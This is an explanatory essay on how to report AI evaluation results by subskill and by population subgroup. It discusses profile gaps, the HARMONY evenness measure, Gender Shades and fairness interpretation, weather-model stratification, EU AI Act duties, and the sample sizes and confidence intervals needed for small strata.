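For a buyer with a shortlist, the differences between models with similar totals matter more. BenchHub compared 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions. Across all pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. BenchHub also computed a profile gap for each pair, the average absolute difference between the two models' accuracies across categories. The median profile gap was 5.02 points across three types of skill (knowledge, reasoning, and values or alignment) and 4.70 points across six broad subjects.

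Even two equally good models would differ somewhat by chance. If both have an accuracy near 50%, where chance variation is largest, and make their errors independently, the standard error of their difference on n items is √(0.5/n). The average size of the difference is about 0.8 times that. If the questions are split equally among the three skills, each skill has about 11,000, and noise alone would produce a profile gap of only about 0.5 points.

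The true shares may be far from equal. If one skill had only 150 questions and the other two divided the rest evenly, the expected gap from noise would be 1.8 points. For that gap to reach 5 points, the smallest skill could have only about 16 questions. Two models also tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the noise in their difference smaller than this calculation assumes. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the typical gap of 5 points.

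The figure has other weaknesses. The profile gap gives every skill the same weight, so one skill can produce most of it. Two models that differ by 1.5 points in knowledge, 1.5 in reasoning and 12 in values have a profile gap of 5, though they are nearly equal in two of the three skills. If the skills differ in answer format, some of the gap could also reflect how well a model follows formatting instructions. The results cover 15 open models but none of the leading commercial ones.

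*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also reports that 29.5% of model pairs change order between science and "art and sports". This is a fair reason not to rely on one ranking, although some of those pairs must have been nearly tied in one of the two subjects.

The case for separate scores weakens as the categories get smaller. BenchHub has 64 narrower subjects and samples up to 150 questions per category in each answer format. With 150 questions, two equally good models would differ by about 4.6 points on average through chance alone. A 5-point difference in a category that size is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better, though it would be strong evidence in a category with 11,000 questions.

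### Measuring evenness with HARMONY

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a second number to report beside the total. Their measure, HARMONY, is meant to show whether the total represents a model's performance across a benchmark's subdomains or reflects only some of them. In the notation used earlier, let wₖ be the share of items in subdomain k, aₖ the model's accuracy there, and A its overall accuracy. Each subdomain gets a mass

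mₖ = wₖ × exp(−((aₖ − A)/b)²)

so a subdomain counts for less if its accuracy is far from the average. Dividing each mass by their sum gives shares pₖ. For K subdomains, HARMONY is the entropy of those shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −(1/log K) Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

It is 1 when the shares are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly all the mass. The bandwidth b is about 1.5 times the accuracies' typical distance from their median, with a minimum of 2 points.

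Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. They then removed very similar questions to make the benchmarks more even. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. They removed a larger share of the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which may explain some of the extra change. They examine this possibility in a separate analysis.

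Three invented models, each with an overall accuracy of 65%, show how the measure can mislead:

| | Accuracy by subdomain | Share of items | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | equal | 0.93 |
| Model U | 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% | equal | 0.93 |
| Model V | 65%, 65% | 90%, 10% | 0.47 |

T's accuracies are spread five times as widely as U's, but both get the same HARMONY because the bandwidth grows with the spread. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say they did not design HARMONY to measure the size of the variation, but a reader could easily assume it does. V gets a low HARMONY because one subdomain has most of the items, even though the total describes both subdomains perfectly. A low HARMONY is a good reason to look at the separate accuracies, but HARMONY can't replace them.

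Uzunoğlu and colleagues also define subdomains by each model's behaviour. Their main method groups questions for which the model assigns similar probabilities to possible answers. This may reveal groups that no human would have thought of, but it gives each model different strata. Sorting weather forecasts by what the forecaster said has the same drawback. They tried a fixed division too, based on the wording of the questions, and got a similar overall picture of the benchmarks.

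### Who decides what a question tests?

Benchmark authors usually assign the subskills themselves. They know what they intended to test, but their categories may not match how people or models answer. For iSkills, a test of computer and information literacy, an expert committee identified seven areas of performance, but the data showed only one factor, and ETS reports only an overall score. Authors also tend to describe a benchmark by its main purpose. In BenchHub, 65.1% of the English questions have a subject label outside their benchmark's advertised subjects.

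BenchHub gets its labels from a small language model trained for the job. On validation questions, it assigned the right skill 96.7% of the time and the right subject 87.1% of the time. Its errors are too few to explain the 65.1%, but they pull subject scores closer together by mixing questions from different subjects. If two subjects of equal size have accuracies 20 points apart and the labeller swaps 12.9% of the questions in each direction, the measured gap shrinks to 14.8 points. Labelling errors also shrink BenchHub's profile gaps if they are unrelated to which model does better, so the true differences between models may be larger than reported.

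Labelling errors distort small categories most, because even a small share of the other questions can be large relative to the category. Suppose 100 questions out of 10,000 test a model's values, and the labeller finds all of them but also puts 1% of the others in that category. The category then contains 100 correctly labelled questions and 99 mislabelled ones, even though 99% of all the labels are right. BenchHub's developers say they checked its robustness to labelling errors of up to 1.5%, which is below the labeller's measured error rate for both skill and subject.

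Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what stops working. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recalling facts, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten human experts who reviewed a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time. For each ability, the team found the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that most affected its answers to those questions. They set the top 1% of the weights in one type of layer to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The ability impact score is

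(original score − score after ablation) / (original score − score from guessing)

A score near 1 means the model loses nearly all its advantage over guessing. On the main model tested, every benchmark depended on more than one ability. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. Removing some abilities improved accuracy on LogiQA by 1 to 2 points.

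Some of the published figures raise doubts about whether the method isolates the abilities it names. Disabling the weights for quantitative reasoning reduced accuracy on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact score of 0.04. It reduced accuracy on the general knowledge questions in NQ-Open from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact score of 0.24. Either factual recall depends more on quantitative reasoning than word problems do, which is hard to believe, or the disabled weights support several abilities. The expert check doesn't settle this because it covered only the questions, not the weights. Kim and colleagues also tested only three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger models might work differently.

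Evaluators should check the labels from all of these methods. Authors' categories are the easiest to understand and to set in advance. A labelling model can apply the same categories to hundreds of thousands of questions, if people check a sample from each category, especially the small ones. Ablation is better for questioning a label such as "logic" than for producing a report's subscores.

### Reports that keep both levels

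A report can give the total and its parts together. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that stores each result at a specific place in a hierarchy:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection reported together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A data set with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
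| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The example is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The hierarchy shows that this figure comes from one split of one benchmark in the family, which makes it easier to spot when a company presents its best split as the total. However, the tool can only organise published results. If a developer never reports the safety-critical split, the card will have no result for it.

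Reuel and colleagues used the tool to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences of that size could hide or produce gaps like those BenchHub found between skills, so readers should be wary of comparing one company's subscores with another's.

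Governments have begun to issue their own guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects public institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and Japan (UK AISI, 2026). In July 2026 the network published guidance on automated testing, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026). *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), describes the intended readers as independent evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

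ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a related post by the network's Canadian member, recommends that reports state, at a minimum, the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The post doesn't ask for scores by subskill, but the same requirements make sense for them. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If 20 of those questions tested one subskill and the model got 17 right, the same calculation would give an interval from 64% to 95%. A reader who saw only the 85% score might take the subskill for a strength, although the interval is too wide to show that.

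ISED also advises evaluators to keep a large part of their test questions private, so that developers can't train on them, and to withhold material that could help someone build a weapon. Burnell and colleagues call for publishing every result on every test case, which conflicts with this advice. Subscores partly resolve this conflict, because an evaluator can publish each subskill's score, the number of items, and a description of what they test without revealing the questions. Readers then depend on the evaluator's categories, since they can't regroup items they haven't seen.

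## Subgroups: what differences between people's results show

An evaluator can label a test question by reading it. Scores for groups of people are harder to produce because someone has to find out which group each person belongs to. Even with good labels, a gap between two groups' scores doesn't by itself show that the system is at fault.

Reporting results by group is older than modern AI. Barocas, Guo and colleagues point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that the US Food and Drug Administration requires it for clinical trials. Face-recognition researchers have broken down their results by race, gender and age since the early 2000s. The best-known example in AI is the audit of face classifiers that Burnell and colleagues cite.

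### Gender Shades

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018). They first examined two existing collections of faces. Women with darker skin made up only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of those in Adience.

They therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries differ widely in typical skin colour. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the others as "darker".

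| Share misclassified | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but 61% to 72% of each program's errors. These figures describe products from 2017. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study led the three companies to address the gaps. One of them later stopped developing face-based systems.

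Groups defined by two or more attributes together are called intersectional. The term comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that Black women's experiences differ from those of women or of Black people overall. The Microsoft results show why such groups need their own scores. The program misclassified 20.8% of darker women, which can't be inferred from its error rates of 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker people. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin tone doesn't predict it either. Compared with lighter men, the error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter women and 6.0 points higher for darker men, which would give 7.7% for darker women. For Face++, the same sum gives 5.9%, but the actual rate was 34.5%.

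Scoring one attribute at a time can miss a problem completely. Suppose a test has equal numbers of people in all four groups, and a program misclassifies 20% of darker women and 20% of lighter men but nobody else. Its error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for darker people and for lighter people.

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones, which could have produced some of the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, a group with both lighter and darker people whose portraits were similar in resolution to the European ones. Within this group, error rates were still between 23.8% and 36.0% for darker women and at most 1.6% for lighter men. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore can't explain most of the gap. But Buolamwini and Gebru don't conclude that skin colour alone caused it, because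 darker skin may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the programs' training data.

### Choices that shape the result

Explaining a gap between subgroups requires a more complex evaluation design than detecting one. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a study of five commercial speech-recognition systems, which made many more errors for Black than for white speakers. The researchers had both groups say the same words, so the part of each system that predicts the next word had the same task for both. The fault therefore probably lay in the part that interprets sounds.

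The same design works for language models. An evaluator could have people write each of 500 medical questions in two dialects and compare the answers pair by pair. Any difference would come from the wording, because the questions would be equally hard in both dialects. But if speakers of the two dialects tend to ask about different illnesses, the test would not show how well the model serves each group in practice.

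Barocas and colleagues also distinguish exploratory evaluations from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and account for everything else that could affect the result. They consider most of the famous evaluations exploratory. In 2019, for example, NIST found that face-recognition systems failed more often to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian. NIST noted that the time between the photographs also differed between groups, which might explain the result.

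Holding such factors constant removes one problem but can also hide part of the gap between subgroups. Poor lighting makes all faces harder for software to detect, especially those with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit photographs will understate the gap. The portraits in *Gender Shades* had consistent lighting and poses, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs. Language models' results can depend on context in the same way, as the side effects of bias training did in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*.

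Evaluators outside the company are more credible, but they can usually see only what goes into a system and what comes out. They may also miss failures that happen before the part they are testing. A program that identifies people has to detect a face first. If the test includes only photographs in which the program detected a face, the results leave out the people it failed to detect. This is the same mistake as excluding runs that time out.

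The data can come from four sources. Reusing an existing collection is cheap, but it may include very few people from a rare group, such as the 22 women in IJB-A. Collecting material from the web lets the evaluator balance the groups, as in *Gender Shades*, but the evaluator usually doesn't ask the people concerned. Records of a system's use reflect real conditions but often lack group labels. Recruiting people costs the most, but only this method makes it easy to ask them which groups they belong to, get their consent and pay them.

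The choice of metric determines whose harm an evaluation measures. If a workplace uses face recognition to control its doors, a false match lets in an intruder and mainly harms the employer, while a failed match locks out an employee. Reporting the gap between groups as a difference can understate it. If a system fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the difference is only nine percentage points, but a non-binary person is ten times as likely to be locked out. A ratio can exaggerate the gap, since rates of 0.001% and 0.01% also differ by a factor of ten, but the higher rate is still only one failure in 10,000.

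### Does a gap show that a system is unfair?

People often treat a performance gap as proof of unfairness. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The system scores worse for one group than for another.
2. A system that served both groups as well as possible would score equally well for both.
3. The test data represent the people the system will be used on.
4. Therefore, the system serves one group worse than it could.

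The argument is valid, but *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris et al., 2025) shows that the second premise is generally false and that the third often fails without anyone noticing.

An invented example shows what is wrong with the second premise. A system selects retired miners to invite for a lung scan based only on whether they worked at the coal face. Of those who did, 80% have lung disease, compared with 10% of those who worked elsewhere in the mine. These risks are the same for local and migrant miners, but the company sent a much larger share of the migrants to the coal face. The system invites everyone who worked there.

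| Per 1,000 miners | Local | Migrant |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at the coal face | 100 (80 ill) | 500 (400 ill) |
| Worked elsewhere | 900 (90 ill) | 500 (50 ill) |
| Accuracy | 89% | 85% |
| Hit rate | 47% | 89% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of invited miners who are ill | 80% | 80% |

No system could estimate the miners' risks better from this information, yet three of the four scores differ between the groups. The system looks unfair to locals if we compare hit rates and unfair to migrants if we compare false-alarm rates.

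Equalizing the hit rates would make things worse. The system could lower the migrants' rate to 47%, but for every 1,000 migrants, it would then miss 188 ill ones whom it now catches. Or it could raise the locals' rate to 89% by inviting 711 more locals, chosen at random from those who worked elsewhere, but 640 of the 711 would be healthy. The gap is still useful to know about because it shows that the system misses more than half of the ill locals and needs more information about them, such as whether they smoked.

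This reasoning assumes that accurate predictions help the people they are about. Pfohl and colleagues state this assumption and warn against taking it for granted. If an insurer used the same predictions to refuse cover, the system would be just as accurate, but its accuracy would harm migrants most.

### Adjusting for differences between groups

Which scores should match depends on why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues work this out with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For a system that makes the best possible use of its inputs but isn't told anyone's group, the simplest cases are:

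| How the groups differ | Example | What should be equal |
|---|---|---|
| They have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | More migrants worked at the coal face | Scores among people with the same inputs |
| They have different rates of illness, but the illness looks the same in both | An infection is more common in one town | Hit rates and false-alarm rates |
| The same inputs mean different risks | One group had dustier jobs away from the coal face | Neither of these in general |

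The first row describes a conditional independence: once we know a person's inputs, their group gives no further information about the outcome. An evaluator can test this by comparing a group's actual score with the score its inputs would lead us to expect. Write m(x) for the average score of everyone in the population with input x, and P(x | a) for the share of group a with that input. The expected score is

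Mₐ = Σₓ P(x | a) m(x)

and the test statistic is Tₐ, the group's actual average score minus Mₐ. If Tₐ is zero apart from sampling error, differences in the inputs explain the gap. This separates the mix of cases from the differences within each stratum, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox.

The system's accuracy is 80% for miners who worked at the coal face and 90% for the others. Half of the migrants belong to each category, so their expected accuracy is 85%. Their actual accuracy is also 85%, so T is zero. If 30% of the migrants who worked elsewhere were ill, instead of 10%, the accuracy for all migrants would fall to 75%, while the expected figure, calculated from all 2,000 miners, would be 81.4%. T would then be −6.4 points. Work history would no longer explain the whole gap, and the system would need either better records of dust exposure or each miner's group as an input.

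Most systems have too many inputs for such a table. Pfohl and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate the probability that a person with given inputs belongs to group a, and use that probability to weight each person's score. They tried this on Californian census data, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in the income task than in the insurance task. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

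A system can have a T of zero and still perform badly. If the system reversed every decision about which miners to invite, its accuracy would be 20% for those who worked at the coal face and 10% for the rest. The migrants' accuracy would be 15%, as their work history predicts, so the system would pass the test. Evaluators therefore need the unadjusted scores too, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend.

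Adjusting for an input also requires judging which explanations are acceptable. If the company sent migrants to the coal face because of prejudice, adjusting for their work history removes the effect of that prejudice from the comparison. That may be right when deciding whom to scan, since the disease is real whatever caused it, but it would be wrong in a study of how the company treated its workers.

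### When the records leave people out

The third premise fails when some people are less likely to appear in the data. Suppose that half the people in each of two equally large groups have a disease, and nothing in the inputs separates the ill from the healthy. A clinic's records include 80% of the healthy people in both groups, but only 50% of the ill people in Group 1 and 25% in Group 2, whose members live farther away. (Pfohl and colleagues use these inclusion rates in one of their simulations.)

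| Per 1,000 people | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 500 |
| Ill and in the records | 250 | 125 |
| Healthy and in the records | 400 | 400 |
| Apparent risk | 38% | 24% |

A system trained on these records without group labels would give everyone a risk of 32%. An evaluator using the same records would conclude that it underestimates the risk for Group 1 and overestimates it for Group 2, but it actually underestimates the risk by 18 points for both. If the developer then gave each group its own apparent risk, the system's predictions would match the records, but they would underestimate the true risk by 12 points for Group 1 and 26 points for Group 2.

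No analysis of these records alone could reveal the mistake. The evaluator needs outside evidence about who is missing, such as a medical survey of randomly chosen homes, or at least an explicit assumption that readers can challenge. The problem would not arise if inclusion in the records depended only on the system's inputs or on the group, because the best model for each group would still be right for the people who are missing.

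### Weather forecasts by country and income

SAFE (Stratified Assessments of Forecasts over Earth) is a software package that combines forecast verification with subgroup reporting by scoring weather models according to where people live. Masi and Balestriero (2025) divided the world into 231 territories (mostly countries), 23 subregions, four income classes, and land and water, and scored six AI models on forecasts of 2020 weather up to ten days ahead.

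They measure error as the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. They measure unfairness as the difference between the largest and smallest errors among the strata. The table gives this difference in degrees Celsius for air temperature at a pressure level about 1.5 kilometres above the sea.

| Strata | GraphCast, 12 hours | GraphCast, 3 days | GraphCast, 10 days | FuXi, 10 days |
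|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 territories | 0.53 | 1.07 | 4.51 | 3.91 |
| 23 subregions | 0.25 | 0.56 | 4.08 | 3.53 |
| 4 income classes | 0.06 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 1.60 |
| Land and water | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

All six models had gaps on every attribute, and the gaps between territories, subregions and income classes grew rapidly after about three days. From about a week ahead, FuXi generally had the smallest gaps. At 12 hours, four of the models did worst in low-income territories, with one negligible exception. Surprisingly, from two days onwards every model's errors increased with income. Masi and Balestriero call this a bias against high-income countries and conclude that AI weather prediction is systematically biased.

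The numbers don't support that conclusion, because the paper doesn't correct for how hard the weather is to predict. Temperatures change much more from day to day in the middle latitudes, where many rich countries lie, than in the tropics, where many poor countries lie. Suppose that always forecasting the normal temperature gives an error of 5 degrees in one country and 1 degree in another, and a model's errors are 2.5 and 0.8 degrees. The model has the larger error in the first country, but its skill there, based on squared error, is 0.75, compared with 0.36 in the second. SAFE uses no reference forecast, so it can't show whether a larger error in one country comes from a weakness in the model or from more changeable weather.

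Changeable weather would also explain why the gaps grow. Forecasts lose skill as they extend further ahead, and their errors come to depend mostly on how much the local weather varies. Even FuXi's advantage might partly reflect smoother forecasts. In the two countries above, a model that always forecast normal temperatures would have a gap of 4 degrees. A model that forecast realistic weather unrelated to what happened would have a gap of 5.7 degrees, because its errors would be √2 times as large in both countries. SAFE would rate the first model as fairer, although neither has any skill.

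The 12-hour results are harder to explain this way, because errors were larger in poorer countries even though temperatures there are steadier. These results give more reason to look for faults in the models or the data. The "observed" weather in SAFE is a reconstruction called ERA5, which combines measurements with a physical model and relies more on the physical model where there are few weather stations.

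The number and size of the strata also affect the largest gap. The largest gap among 231 territories will usually exceed the largest gap among four income classes, even if the territories differ only by chance. Masi and Balestriero removed outliers and found much the same pattern. But their grid cells are more than 100 kilometres wide in most inhabited places, and a cell counts towards every territory it touches, so the score for the Vatican City stratum describes a large part of central Italy.

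A farmer or an emergency planner still needs the raw errors, because they show how far off a forecast in their country is likely to be. The next step would be to compute skill relative to the local climate within each territory, to find out whether the models perform worse in some countries than they could. Masi and Balestriero leave the causes of the gaps to future work.

### What European law requires

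The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state a system's overall accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific persons or groups it is meant for (European Commission, *Article 13*). High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 10, as the law firm CMS summarises it, also requires training and test data to have appropriate statistical properties for those groups.

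These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they will take effect in 2028.

The words "when appropriate" give developers considerable discretion. The provision doesn't specify the groups, the metric or the number of people to test, so a company could report accuracy for men and women without reporting it for darker-skinned women. It also covers only performance figures, so a developer of the system for miners could comply by publishing the two hit rates. Readers would probably draw the wrong conclusion from them unless the developer also explained the difference in work history.

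### Privacy, categories and unnamed groups

Reporting by group requires data on people's race, health or religion, which privacy law protects because others can use it to harm them. The same EU amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). People may still object to processing that the law allows. Barocas and colleagues note that some may not want their group evaluated at all, even if the evaluation would uncover a problem, because a list of the group's members can itself be dangerous. An evaluator can reduce the risk by asking volunteers for their details and publishing only group scores, though volunteers may differ from everyone else.

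Race and gender are social categories whose boundaries vary between countries and over time, and official documents may contradict how people describe themselves. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type rather than race partly because racial labels are unstable. For gender, they had to use "male" and "female" because the programs they tested output only those two labels. They assigned these labels from names, titles and appearance, so their results can't show how the programs treated non-binary people. It is better to ask people how they identify, but evaluators who use old records or photographs from the web usually can't.

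Observable properties, such as glasses or hairstyle, avoid some of these disputes. But if a program fails for women with short hair, reporting the result only by hair length would not show that the failure affects women. Evaluators can report both, provided they don't treat one as a reliable sign of the other.

Groups that nobody thought to name are the hardest to protect. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so the 1,270 people in *Gender Shades* would supply, on average, little more than one person for each. Barocas and colleagues suggest using decision trees, which repeatedly split the data on whichever attribute best separates good results from bad ones. This can find a failing group that no expert had listed, such as older women with glasses in poor light. But with so many possible groups, some will look bad by chance. An evaluator who finds a failing group this way should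 treat the finding as a hypothesis and test it on new people from that group.

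## How many test cases each stratum needs

To test a suspected weakness on new people, an evaluator has to decide how many to recruit. The answer depends on how far a score can stray from the truth by chance. The standard error measures this: it is the standard deviation of the scores that a system would get on endless random samples of the same size. For a score that is the share of correct answers, it equals

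SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

where a is the true accuracy and n is the number of cases. A model with an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.3 points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which here means within 2.5 points.

If the evaluator divides those 1,000 items into 20 strata of 50, each stratum's score has a standard error of 5.7 points and can easily be 11 points too high or too low. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% in all 20 strata. On average, the worst of the 20 scores will be about 69% and the best about 90%. Readers of the report would see an apparent gap of 21 points between the model's strongest and weakest subskills, although the model is equally accurate on all of them. If the evaluator wrote 50 new items for the "weakest" subskill, the model's expected score on them would be 80%.

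### Detecting a gap

To plan a comparison of two groups, an evaluator needs to choose two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of announcing a gap when there is none, and the power is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. With the usual choices of 5% and 80%, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2a(1 − a)/δ²

where δ is the size of the gap. For accuracies near 80%, this gives:

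| Gap to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 60 |
| 10 points | about 250 |
| 5 points | about 1,000 |
| 2 points | about 6,300 |
| 1 point | about 25,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases. With 50 cases in each group, the evaluator has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is 22 points or more, so finding no significant difference is very weak evidence that the groups perform equally well.

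NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a benchmark's power before choosing it, and to measure the components of a skill separately. Anyone who does both has to check the power for each component, and many benchmarks will fail that check. Sample sizes shrink even faster for intersecting subgroups than for subskills. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospital records. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

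Expert labels make large strata expensive. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a collection of 510 legal contracts of 25 types that cost an estimated $2 million to annotate. That is about 20 contracts per type and almost $4,000 per contract. At the same price, annotating 1,000 contracts of each type would cost nearly $100 million.

### Error bars for small strata

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI researchers to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score, which few did at the time. He calculates the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution.

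Bowyer and colleagues object that a stratum often has too few cases for Miller's interval to be accurate. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using true accuracies they had chosen, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, Miller's 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. If a model gets 19 out of 20 questions right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the model gets all 20 right, the interval has zero width.

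They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score and z is 1.96. For 19 correct out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely gives the same rounded figures. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations favoured the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from that distribution. But in their simulations with other distributions, its coverage generally did not fall below that of Miller's interval. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it for small strata.

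A better interval can't make up for missing data, though. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper, FrontierMath had around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Similarly, The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only 5 of the 228 software tasks in METR's test take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. If a model solved three of those five, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 88%. METR can still calculate a longer time horizon by fitting a curve to the results on all the tasks, but the curve's position at 16 hours and beyond then depends mostly on shorter tasks. Adding long tasks is slow, since a person would need 16,000 hours, or about eight working years, to complete 1,000 tasks of 16 hours each.

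### When 1,000 cases are not 1,000 cases

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. That fails when questions come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding the correlations within each cluster to the variance:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the mark on question i, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. He applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A good rule for planning such a test is to consider the number of sources as well as the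 number of questions in each stratum, as the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) suggests.

Clusters can also change what an evaluator concludes about subgroups. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed 4,282 recordings of just 105 people from the study of speech recognition for Black and white speakers. Treating every recording as independent, they found that the combination of race and gender affected error rates beyond the separate effects of each. When they first averaged the error rates across each person's recordings, the separate effects remained but the evidence for an additional combined effect disappeared. They don't rule out such an effect, since 105 speakers may be too few to detect it.

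Running the same question several times reduces the error that comes from a model's inconsistent answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and asking each question K times multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two runs reduce the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a stratum of 50 such questions, the standard error would fall from 7.1 points with one run to no less than 4.1 with many.

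Whether to add more runs per question or more questions depends on the stratum. NIST's *New Report* describes two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their results varied widely between questions. On a task about spotting invalid arguments, they were less consistent on each question and varied less between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the argument task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

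The size of the error also depends on what a score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind that summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. If a stratum contains every form that a tax office uses, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, and the ordinary standard error is too large. But 50 questions labelled "reasoning" are a sample of the reasoning questions someone could have written. Readers usually care about the rest of them too, so the wider interval from the ordinary standard error is the right one. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without any clear difference in generalized accuracy.

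### Looking at many strata

An evaluator who tests 20 independent strata at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false "difference", since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is 0.64. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the evaluator tests each stratum at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, even if the strata are not independent. The correction also lowers power, so detecting a 5-point gap near 80% would take about 1,900 cases per group instead of 1,000. Comparing two groups in each of 20 strata would then take more than 76,000 cases.

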